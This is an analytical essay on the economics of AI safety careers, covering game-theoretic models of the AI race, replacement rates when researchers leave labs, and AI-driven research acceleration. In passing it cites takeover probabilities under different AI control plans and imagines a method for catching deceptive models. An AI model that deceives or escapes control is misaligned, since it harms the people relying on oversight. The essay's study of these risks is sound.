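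These percentages look too high on the paper's own assumptions. Jones values the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would total 158% and still leave a third of that risk in place. The model seems to compare the value of a life with one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten years. Spending a year's income, $85,000 per person, would remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk. That reduction is worth $25,000 per person, so a selfish population would not pay for it.

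Selfish people would still each pay up to $100,000 to remove a 1% risk if a remedy existed at that price. How much they should spend depends on how much safety a dollar buys, and Jones's baseline assumes it buys far less than the estimates for individual careers do. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones suggested spending at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and said the right number was far above current spending. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without any special concern for distant generations, justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

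None of this gives a lone researcher a selfish reason to act. In Jones's model everyone pays at once, so each person gives up 15.8% of their income and gets the protection that everyone's money buys. A person who paid their share alone would lose about $13,000 a year without becoming noticeably safer. A tax can solve this problem, and Jones suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research. A researcher can also act out of conscience, but that isn't a selfish motive.

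### Is building AI a prisoner's dilemma?

In capabilities work, a selfish person faces the opposite choice, between taking a private gain and sparing everyone a risk. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if all defect than if none do. Jones told Gilson that the race between labs is "a classic prisoner's dilemma", and imagined a lab reasoning, "Even if I slow down, whatever happens is going to happen." The argument for staying rests on the same premise, applied to a researcher instead of a company.

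AI Impacts gives the example of a person choosing between a $100 AI lawyer and a $10,000 human one. The person cares about humanity and believes that the AI has bad motives and that handing resources to such systems is slowly disempowering humanity. But their own purchase adds very little to the problem, so they hire the AI. People who risk humanity for private gain will take too much risk, because most of the harm falls on others.

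Critics reply that the people racing to build AI are also risking their own lives. On this view, a builder who raises their own chance of dying early is harming themselves rather than exploiting the group, perhaps because they haven't understood the danger. If that is right, calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma does harm, because it wrongly implies that building is in people's selfish interest.

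Both sides can be right, for different numbers. Suppose 10,000 people build advanced AI, and each adds 10 microdooms, the effect that *AI risk and the rational voter* imagined for an average lab worker. Together they add ten percentage points of risk. Each values their own life at $10 million and gains $500,000 more from this job than from the next best one. A researcher who looks only at money and personal survival then faces these payoffs:

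| | The other 9,999 refrain | The other 9,999 build |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher refrains | $0 | −$999,900 |
| Researcher builds | +$499,900 | −$500,000 |

Building leaves a researcher $499,900 better off in both columns, because their own contribution to the risk costs them only $100. But if all researchers build, each ends up $500,000 worse off than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if the other numbers stay the same, it remains one for any private gain between $100 and $1 million.

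The critics would be right about an individual only if the gain were less than $100 or the researcher single-handedly added at least five percentage points of risk. A chief executive who decides whether to deploy a dangerous model could add that much risk, but an engineer on a large team could hardly do so. AI Impacts therefore seems right about most lab employees.

If building paid each of them more than $1 million, selfish builders would prefer that everybody built, even at a 10% risk of death, because the money would outweigh the danger for each of them. Average equity of $44 million is well above that limit. The builders would have no dilemma among themselves, and the harm would fall on everyone outside the labs. But this upper limit is much less certain than the lower one, because people who will accept a few hundred dollars for a tiny risk may refuse any sum for a one-in-ten chance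 of death.

Much of the published dispute is about labs and countries, which can add far more risk than one employee. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) separates the fact that groups are racing from the claim that going fast is good for them, "even selfishly". Grace compares the groups to cities that are each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through their own gates. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so a neighbour's haste is not a good reason to bring one in.

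*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, turns this into a calculation. W is the value of winning the race with a safe AI, and losing to a rival's safe AI costs the same amount. D is the size of the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and p is the chance of that. If nobody builds, nothing happens. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses from the race itself cancel out. One side's payoffs are:

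| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0 | −(1 − p)W − pD |
| Build | (1 − p)W − pD | −pD |

If the rival builds, building is always better, because doom is equally likely either way and a builder might win. If the rival refrains, building is better only when (1 − p)W exceeds pD, that is, when p is below W/(W + D). Below that threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to refrain as long as the other does. For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. It falls to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad, and rises to 50% if the two are equal in size.

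The difference matters for politics because in a stag hunt both sides benefit from an agreement to stop, and the hard part is being sure that the other will comply. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for two superpowers in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if a state races. When the harm from losing control is great enough, pausing becomes each state's best choice. When it is smaller and the rivals are nearly level, both race. Between these cases, the leader pauses and the laggard sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a stable pause is limited now but growing as more people come to fear the technology.

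*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the prize goes almost entirely to the winner while the catastrophe strikes everybody, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect a player's decision to deploy. Players hold back only if they face a private penalty twice the size of the shared loss. The two sides differ mainly over whether one player's restraint makes disaster less likely. Even under the LessWrong model, a player should build if a rival will certainly build. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the rival's behaviour isn't fixed and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

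Payoffs can also create a dilemma over a whole game even when they look harmless in each round. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which each player earns 2 points per round if both choose unsafe development, and only 1 if both choose safe development. But unsafe players also build up a private risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. If the risk is above about 13%, both would do better by always being safe.

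None of these thresholds apply to an individual researcher, because a lab that stops building might remove a large part of the danger, while an employee who stops working removes perhaps ten microdooms. Pausing could therefore be in Anthropic's interest even if each employee has a selfish interest in working until the company pauses.

### When one contribution can decide the outcome

A researcher's expected personal benefit is so small because one career changes the risk so little. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a situation in which one person's action can decide the outcome. Each of N people receives a benefit U if at least one of them acts, and whoever acts loses K. One volunteer is enough, so everyone hopes that somebody else will do it.

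If nobody else acts, a selfish person should, provided that U is larger than K. If someone else surely will, they shouldn't. When the players can't coordinate and all reason alike, each acts with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting. The chance that any one person stays silent is then

q = (K/U)^(1/(N − 1))

and the chance that everybody does is q^N.

Suppose several researchers at a lab each notice the same flaw in a safety test. If nobody reports it, the flaw will add 0.1 percentage points to everyone's risk of death, and avoiding that is worth $10,000 to each of them. Whoever reports it will get into trouble with the boss, which is as bad for them as losing $1,000. The more researchers notice the flaw, the more likely it is that nobody reports it. With two researchers, each reports it with a probability of 90%, and there is a 1% chance that neither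 does. With ten, each reports it with a probability of only 23%, and the chance that nobody does rises to about 8%. With 100, that chance is close to 10%.

In this case, fear of death gives a selfish researcher a real reason to act, particularly if they suspect that no one else has noticed the flaw. But the flaw accounts for 1,000 microdooms, about 20 times the estimate for an entire career, and one report is enough to fix it. Self-interest may therefore justify a single brave act at a critical moment without justifying 40 years of ordinary work.

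In other situations the group needs many contributions, and disaster follows if the total falls short. Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this with students in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Each player in a group of six started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost it all with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

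If the group reached the target, a player who had paid a fair share of €20 would keep €20. If nobody paid, each player would expect to keep €4 under the 90% risk, €20 under the 50% risk and €36 under the 10% risk. A selfish group therefore had a clear reason to reach the target only under the 90% risk. Even then, only five of the ten groups reached it, though the others narrowly missed. One group in ten succeeded under the 50% risk and none under the 10% risk.

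In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied what the players knew. Players in groups of ten could make non-binding pledges before they contributed. When they knew that the group needed 150 tokens to avert the loss, most groups averted it, even if they were unsure how bad the loss would be. When they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 tokens, nearly every group fell short.

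This happens because an uncertain threshold weakens each player's incentive to contribute. If the threshold is known to be 150 tokens and the group has exactly 150, a player who withholds one causes the disaster. If every threshold between 100 and 200 is equally likely, each token lowers the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point, and nine-tenths of that benefit goes to the other players. Safety researchers also face an uncertain threshold, because nobody knows how much safety work would be enough.

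The experiments can't show how AI researchers will behave. The players were students who risked small sums for a short time, and they all accepted the same stated odds, while people in AI disagree about whether there is any danger. They played in groups of six and ten, which are closer in size to a project team than to a field of thousands. Players could contribute only by giving up money, whereas a safety researcher is paid to contribute. If the pay is good enough, a selfish person will do the work even if their contribution wouldn't decide the outcome and they don't fear for their life.

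## What changes when someone who builds AI leaves, and does a replacement undo it?

Good pay also keeps people in capabilities work, where a departure would lower the risk mainly by slowing AI down and giving the world more time to prepare. A capabilities researcher thinking of quitting therefore needs to know how long their absence would delay AI, and how much safer that delay would make everybody.

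### From a resignation to a delay

For each year of absence, the reduction in risk is roughly

share of research labour lost × effect of labour on the pace of progress × (1 − replacement rate) × risk removed per year of delay

Economists call the effect of labour on the pace of AI progress an elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.5, losing 1% of the labour slows progress by about 0.5%. It is below 1 because progress also depends on computing power, and the people who remain can use the leaver's share of that computing power.

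The numbers in this example are only illustrative. If 10,000 people do equally useful research on frontier AI and one of them leaves, research labour falls by 0.01%. With an elasticity of 0.5, progress slows by 0.005%, which is a delay of 26 minutes over a year. If a full year's delay would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms, a 26-minute delay lowers it by 0.5 microdooms. If others end up doing 80% of the leaver's work, the delay shrinks to about five minutes and the benefit to 0.1 microdooms.

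At $10 million per life, 0.1 microdooms is worth $1 a year to the person who leaves, counting only their own life. Across everyone now alive, it amounts to 800 expected deaths.

The delay grows only for as long as the researcher would otherwise have stayed. Before accounting for a replacement, it totals a little over four hours if dangerous AI is ten years away, and less than one hour if it is two years away.

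### Better inputs

The elasticity is the input that researchers have studied most. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that algorithms improve in proportion to

(speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

The post attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so the elasticity for AI progress as a whole is about 0.55 × 2/3, or 0.37. It also lists exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible, which would put the elasticity between 0.2 and 0.47.

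Even an exponent of 0.37 is probably too high for one resignation, because it describes what happens when everybody works faster, and Redwood Research considers extra speed much more useful than the same increase in headcount. Ten people get in each other's way and sometimes try the same idea, so when one of them leaves, some of that duplication ends too.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how labour and computing power combine. In its baseline model, the two are substitutes, so a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. In a version that accounts for the scale of the most advanced AI models, they are complements, so each is of limited use without the other. If they are complements and computing power is scarcer, losing one researcher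 would barely change the experiments a lab runs, and the elasticity would be close to zero. If researchers are scarcer, it could be close to 1.

The value of a year's delay is harder to estimate. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes how much time for safety work different levels of political will might allow. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and provides ten years. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Charbel Raphael lists the chance of an AI takeover under each plan: 7% for A, 13% for B and 20% for C. Going from the middle of Plan C's range to the middle of Plan B's adds about a year and a half and lowers the risk by seven percentage points, or about 4.5 points per year. Going from there to Plan A adds eight years but lowers the risk by only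 another six points, or 0.75 points per year.

These rates almost certainly overstate the effect of time alone. The plans with more time also have more political will behind them, and the company or government deliberately spends that time on safety. A lab that is one researcher short just works a little more slowly. The listed risk is 45% in Plan D, where a small team inside the company has minimal support. A few months' lead can hardly explain all of the 25-point gap between Plans C and D.

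The logarithmic model of the safety field gives a lower value. In that model, a year's delay allows one more year of growth in the field, which removes about a third of a percentage point of risk.

Delay could also increase risk, because safe advanced AI might protect humanity from other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* therefore considers total existential risk, the cumulative chance of a catastrophe from any source. *Differential technological development*, published on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimates this added risk with a simple model. It uses a survey from a conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19%, including five percentage points from AI. Spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, the other 14 points come to 0.16 points a year. The model assumes that safe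 advanced AI would make these other risks negligible, which is a generous assumption about AI's benefits. Subtracting 0.16 from the logarithmic model's 0.33 gives a net reduction in risk of 0.17 points per year of delay.

The table shows what these values imply when one of 10,000 researchers leaves and the elasticity is 0.37. Before accounting for a replacement, the departure delays AI progress by 19 minutes a year.

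| Risk removed by a year's delay | Microdooms per year, no replacement | Microdooms per year, 80% replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 points | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 1 point | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 4.5 points | 1.7 | 0.33 |

The largest figure in the table is more than 100 times the smallest. Over ten years, the largest adds up to 17 microdooms, about the same as a whole career in safety research under the logarithmic model, and the smallest to about a tenth of a microdoom. The share of labour is also uncertain, because nobody knows how many people actually advance the frontier. For someone who does the work of ten average researchers, every figure would be ten times as large.

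### When leaving helps a less careful lab

The table treats the whole industry as one team, but someone who quits slows down their own lab. If that lab is more careful than its rivals, the departure may raise the risk.

Suppose two labs employ 5,000 researchers each. They are level on average, but either could be up to a year ahead, with every lead equally likely. A researcher quits the careful lab and nobody replaces them. With an elasticity of 0.5, the lab falls behind by 53 minutes a year. It would have finished first only half the time, so the expected delay to the first dangerous AI is 26 minutes. If a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, 26 minutes lowers it by 0.5 microdooms.

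But the careful lab's chance of finishing first also falls, by 0.005 percentage points. If the rival's AI is five percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe, this adds 2.5 microdooms, so the resignation raises the risk by a net two microdooms a year. The two effects cancel out if the rival's AI is only one percentage point more likely to cause a catastrophe. If the researcher leaves the less careful lab instead, both effects lower the risk, by three microdooms in total.

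So in a close race, which lab a person leaves may matter more than how long a delay they cause. This helps the argument for staying only if the race is close, because an hour's delay won't change whether a lab wins if it is two years ahead or two years behind.

The lab also has to be more careful than its rivals, and its own staff are poorly placed to judge whether it is. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) warns that employees are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions", and that commercial pressure pushes all the companies towards similar behaviour. It adds that progress at one lab may speed up the others through racing, leaks and published results. To the extent that this happens, slowing a careful lab also slows its rivals, which increases the benefit of delay and reduces the harm from changing which lab wins.

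A researcher who leaves for a competitor does not slow the industry as a whole. The move only changes one company's lead over the other, by about twice as much as if the researcher had stopped working on AI.

A careful government in charge of AI could face a similar problem. The longer it waits, the greater the chance that a war or a change of leadership hands the technology to worse people. If that chance were 1% a year and such a handover made catastrophe 20 percentage points more likely, each year of delay would add 0.2 percentage points of risk.

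### How a lab fills an empty post

The 80% replacement rate in the example is a guess, but a simple model of hiring can produce a similar number. Suppose the leaver would have stayed for three more years. The post stays empty for three months, and the successor works at half speed for the next three and is 93% as good as the leaver after that. The lab loses about 6.7 months of work out of 36, so the replacement rate is 81%.

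The 93% depends on how well labs choose. If 100 people apply and their interview scores follow a normal distribution, the best score is on average 0.36 standard deviations above the second-best. Interviews predict performance imperfectly, so if the correlation between scores and performance is 0.5, the expected gap in performance is 0.18 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is 40% of an average person's output, the runner-up would do about 7% less work. The gap would be much larger if a few researchers account for most of the progress and the lab can tell who they are.

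This is the replacement rate for one lab, but the pace of AI depends on the whole industry. If the successor comes from another frontier lab, that lab may fill its own vacancy from a third. This chain of vacancies ends when somebody arrives from outside capabilities work or an employer gives up on filling the post. If the last hire comes from a bank or a physics department, the industry has regained a worker. The same is true if they come from a safety organisation, but safety work has then lost one.

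Standard supply and demand gives the industry's replacement rate. Let S be the percentage by which the supply of researchers rises when pay rises by 1%, and D the percentage by which labs cut their hiring. When one person withdraws, pay rises very slightly, and the share of the lost labour that the market replaces is

S / (S + D)

If the elasticity of supply (S) is 4 and the elasticity of demand (D) is 1, the market replaces 80% of the labor lost when researchers quit. But people take years to learn this work, so supply may barely respond at first. If S is 0.25 and D is still 1, the market replaces only 20%. Replacement should therefore be more complete after five years than after six months, which matters to people who expect dangerous AI soon. If the labs would hire the same number of people at any salary, D is zero and they replace everyone who leaves.

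The labs' pay suggests good replacements are scarce. A company would hardly spend more than $1 million a year on an average employee if someone equally good would do the job for half that. But some of that money may go toward keeping staff away from competitors. A researcher can be very valuable to one lab in its race against another without making much difference to when the first dangerous AI arrives.

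### What happens when leading scientists die or move

Economists have studied what happens to a field when it suddenly loses or gains good researchers. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. They compared the dead scientists' co-authors with people whose eminent co-authors were still alive. After the death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. The loss depended more on whether a co-author and the dead scientist had worked on similar ideas than on whether they had worked in the same place.

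This is evidence that a replacement doesn't fully make up for losing someone, at least when that person is exceptional. The group can also lose more than the leaver's own output. If a leading AI researcher has 20 close collaborators and each becomes 6% less productive, the group loses the equivalent of 1.2 more people's work. But an ordinary engineer is not a superstar, and someone who resigns, unlike someone who dies suddenly, can hand over their projects first.

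A later study found that the field as a whole may not suffer. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin followed the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Former collaborators published less in those subfields, but people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own area.

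In AI labs, a famous researcher's departure could therefore speed up progress by letting others pursue a better approach. The same could happen in safety research if a respected figure has drawn too many people into an unpromising programme. But the newcomers in the study were academics who could choose their own topics. In a lab, managers decide which approaches get computing power, and they can drop a weak one without waiting for its main advocate to leave.

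After 1992, hundreds of Soviet mathematicians settled in the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the effects in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). The newcomers were strong in some areas of mathematics and had done little in others, so Borjas and Doran could compare Americans who faced a lot of new competition with those who faced little. Americans who faced a lot became less productive, and were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing and less likely to write outstanding papers. The newcomers' work filled the gap, but there was no sign that it greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

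The likely reason is that universities had a limited number of posts, so many newcomers took places that others would have had. A mathematician who leaves therefore frees a place, and the field loses little. How far this holds for AI depends on what limits the labs. They have been hiring quickly, so posts are probably less of a constraint than in mathematics. But if the limit is computing power for experiments, an additional researcher mostly competes with colleagues for it, so a departure leaves more for them. The elasticity already includes this effect, so counting it again in the replacement rate would be a mistake.

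### Is replacement a good excuse?

80,000 Hours does not think a replacement undoes the effect of leaving. Labs choose imperfectly, but an offer is still some reason to think that a person would do the job better than the next candidate, and so would do more harm if the job is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the labs are short of talent, so another worker means more work gets done. 80,000 Hours also thinks that replacement is usually too hard to model to be an important factor, and that there is a strong moral case against doing harmful work even if somebody else would do it.

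The points about offers and salaries show that replacement is incomplete, so leaving does change something, but they don't show that replacement is small. In the hiring example, the chosen candidate was 7% better than the next one, and the lab still recovered 81% of the work. The difficulty of modelling replacement doesn't justify leaving it out, because that amounts to assuming a replacement rate of zero.

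An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours defends capabilities work on different grounds. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds only 1/6,000 to the field. The adviser thinks a safety-minded person could gain far more by learning from capabilities work and using that experience later.

If the elasticity is 0.5 and each year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, a researcher who supplies 1/6,000 of the labour adds about 0.8 microdooms a year, or 0.17 after 80% replacement. With that replacement, five years of capabilities work adds about 0.8 microdooms. It also takes five years from a 40-year safety career that would avert 16 microdooms, so about two fewer are averted. The remaining 35 years would have to be about 20% more productive to make up for both, or about 44% without any replacement. A 20% gain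 doesn't seem hard for a new graduate to achieve, but it might be for an experienced safety researcher. 80,000 Hours is wary of such arguments, because people can use them to justify unethical behaviour, but doesn't rule them out.

Some opponents of AI labs tell engineers never to join one, even to do safety work. In their view, a lab's main product is research that brings superhuman AI closer, and most of its safety work either helps sell the next model or gives the company an excuse to keep scaling. They also reject the argument that a safety-minded engineer should take the job because a less concerned one would otherwise take it. That argument holds only if the engineer is no better at capabilities work than the other candidate, does more for safety, and could not do more good elsewhere, for example in policy. Even if the engineer meets the first two conditions, these opponents find it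 odd to make humanity's future depend on an engineer not being too good at the job.

They also argue against other common reasons for joining a lab. Labs keep their most sensitive information for senior staff, so a new recruit is unlikely to be the one who discovers an imminent danger. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and may wait too long for evidence clear enough to convince outsiders. Anyone good enough to get hired can probably already do useful research somewhere else.

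These are better arguments against joining than for leaving. A senior researcher already has the access that a recruit lacks, and may be one of the few people who could recognise a danger and prove it. The opponents also doubt that one extra safety researcher at a lab would substantially improve humanity's chances, yet they call joining a lab one of the gravest mistakes a person can make. If one person's work is too small to help much, it is hard to see how it could do so much harm. They could reply that the mistake is grave for moral reasons, but that would not be a claim about the odds of extinction.

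80,000 Hours disagrees with them about safety jobs. It argues that people who work on alignment, security or safe deployment can lower the risk even at a company that raises it overall. They also have better models, more computing power and stronger colleagues there than they would outside, it says. But it thinks the vast majority of jobs at the labs, including sales and human resources, mainly speed up AI progress, and it advises people to avoid those jobs unless they trust the company's leadership a great deal.

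### Are safety posts harder to refill?

Safety researchers may be harder to replace than capabilities researchers. 80,000 Hours describes many safety posts as very hard to fill because they require great skill, a detailed understanding of the risks, and sometimes many years of experience. Capabilities teams can recruit from every technology company and computer science department, but safety teams also want people who have thought hard about how AI could go wrong, and there are far fewer of them.

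The chain of vacancies is also likely to end differently when a safety researcher leaves a lab. The lab can outbid a nonprofit or a government institute for a replacement, but the government institute cannot easily outbid anybody, so its vacancy may go unfilled. The safety field would then have lost a person even though the lab's safety team was back at full strength.

A lab may also choose not to replace safety staff who leave. In the spring of 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team quit, citing a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly had not provided it. After the resignations, OpenAI dissolved the team. The team had apparently lost the company's backing before anyone quit, so the resignations may not have caused its end. But OpenAI certainly didn't fully replace the people who left, and it is hard to imagine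 a lab dissolving its model-training team because a few people quit.

But safety organisations often have a fixed budget and plenty of applicants. When a junior evaluator leaves, somebody almost as good may start within weeks. The difference in how easily safety and capabilities researchers can be replaced is probably greatest for senior people and small for beginners.

Suppose the replacement rate is 50% for an experienced safety researcher and 80% for a capabilities researcher. If a 40-year safety career prevents 16 microdooms, or 0.4 a year, leaving would add 0.2 microdooms a year. If each year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, leaving capabilities work would remove about 0.07 microdooms a year. These figures give some support to a safety researcher who thinks their work matters more than a capabilities colleague's, but they don't support the claim that the colleague's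 departure would change nothing.

### When AI systems do the research

All the estimates so far assume that humans do the research, which is less true every month. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR's staff spent more than 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and including other developers' models in the analysis lowers the estimate to 1.4.

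METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%, arguing that Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its faster researchers more computing power for experiments.

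If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, since labour is only one of the inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. After allowing for the easiest ideas being found first, Cotra arrives at roughly tenfold, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched this by hiring more people, however many it hired. Kwa (2026) had estimated a smaller speedup in July. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa thought this meant about 2.5 times as much research output per person from coding agents alone.

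When AI contributes to research, the effect of one person leaving depends on whether it makes researchers more productive or works without them. If AI makes each of 10,000 researchers ten times as productive, one departure still removes one part in 10,000 of the research, and the illustrative delay is still 26 minutes a year. But if AI systems do nine-tenths of the research on their own, one departure removes one part in 100,000. The delay falls to 2.6 minutes a year and the benefit falls from 0.5 microdooms a year to 0.05, before accounting for any replacement.

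For now, AI at Anthropic seems closer to multiplying researchers' work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without humans, though researchers reported "signs of life".

Partial automation can even make some people more important. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that human labour may become a bottleneck if AI can help with only some parts of research. In an example from Kwa's calculations, researchers initially spend half their time coding, and coding and their other work are fairly strong complements. After an eightfold rise in code output, they would spend only 17% of their time coding and the rest on work such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Losing someone with unusually good judgement about experiments would then matter more than before,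 and losing someone who mainly wrote code would matter less.

The bottleneck may not last. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks as AI improves. The few people who can do the remaining tasks could become more important for a while, until AI can do those too and no individual's labour matters much. That period may be short. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If so, a capabilities researcher who plans to quit to slow AI down would achieve more by leaving now than by waiting two years for more shares to vest.

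AI also makes people easier to replace. When someone leaves, colleagues can immediately give some of their tasks to AI agents, and a new recruit can ask an agent to explain unfamiliar code. This should raise the replacement rate most for routine work, where it was already highest.

AI may automate safety research more slowly than capabilities research. METR's estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks, where a score shows whether the model has improved. Some safety work is like that, such as testing whether a model can break into a computer. But no score can yet show whether a much more capable AI would still behave well when nobody could stop it, so humans will probably have to judge that kind of research for longer. If so, a safety researcher's share of the labour in their field will fall more slowly than a capabilities researcher's, and the harm from leaving safety work will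 grow relative to the benefit of leaving capabilities work.

This also depends on how much computing power the labs give their safety teams, because a researcher with few AI agents gets little help from them. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the allocation of computing power as one of three measurements the company is sharing with the public. If most computing power goes to capabilities, AI will help the people who build dangerous systems more than those trying to make them safe.

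## May a very small chance of making a difference be treated as zero?

Most of the estimates so far are tiny. On most assumptions, leaving capabilities work removes less than one microdoom a year, and a whole safety career in today's field removes about 16. Many people would ignore a chance of that size, and *AI risk and the rational voter* suggested that a lab worker could reasonably do so.

People may ignore a very small chance of making a difference because they think it is too small to matter, or because they think nobody really knows what it is. These are separate objections. The chance of winning a lottery with a million tickets is tiny but easy to calculate exactly. The chance that AI will cause a catastrophe may be large, but experts' estimates of it differ by more than a factor of ten. Both objections can be raised against the estimates for one researcher. Most of the philosophical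 argument is about size, so this section assumes for now that the estimates are right.

### Parfit's five mistakes

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people make five mistakes in "moral mathematics" when they work out what one person adds to a large group's efforts.

One mistake is to credit each person with an equal share of what the group achieves. Parfit imagines 100 miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people must stand on a platform to lift them out, and four are ready. A fifth person could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people single-handedly. Going elsewhere saves ten more lives, because the miners will be rescued either way. But if the five shared the credit equally, the fifth person's share would be 20 lives, so joining would look better than saving ten. Dividing the safety field's achievements by its headcount to estimate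 one researcher's effect is the same mistake.

Parfit also thought it a mistake to look only at single acts when several people do harm together. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither shooter changed whether he died. Parfit concluded that we must consider what the two did together, but he took this back in a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*. This issue bears on whether taking part in a joint harm is wrong, which is separate from whether one person changes the odds.

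The remaining three mistakes are to ignore small chances, small effects and imperceptible effects, even when they involve a great many people. Parfit made the argument about chances in *Correspondence*, a 1981 letter to a philosophy journal, and repeated it in the book. Most of us would want a nuclear engineer to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, even though it may be silly to worry about the same chance of killing one person.

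A very small chance also matters if people take it often enough. Suppose engineers ignore any risk as small as one in a million, and every component of a reactor has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. With 100 reactors of 1,000 components each, the world runs the risk a million times in ten days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is 63%.

Parfit illustrates small effects by imagining a thousand wounded men lying in the desert, desperately thirsty. A thousand other people each have a pint of water and can pour it into a cart, which will carry the water to the men to be shared equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he wouldn't notice. If everyone kept their water for that reason, the men would get nothing.

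Some philosophers reply that relief nobody can feel isn't relief. Parfit disagreed but admitted that their view was plausible. He thought it much less plausible to say that a very small chance is no chance at all. The researcher's case is about chances, because their work makes it slightly less likely that everyone dies rather than making everyone's death slightly milder.

### One chance in T

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains how an act that almost certainly changes nothing can still have a substantial expected effect. A butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases make no difference to the butcher's orders, but every 25th sale triggers an order for another crate. A shopper who knows nothing else has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to be raised and killed. The expected effect is one chicken, and it would be the same for crates of any size. If every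 T-th purchase triggers an order for T chickens, then

(1/T) × T = 1

Safety research can also advance in large steps. Suppose 20 people are needed to finish a method for catching deceptive models before the first dangerous model arrives, and the method is useless if it is late. Each additional 20 people could finish another method, and each method removes 200 microdooms. A researcher who has no idea how many others will work on the problem has a 1 in 20 chance of deciding whether one more method is ready in time. The researcher's expected effect is 200/20, or 10 microdooms, the same as if each person removed 10 on their own.

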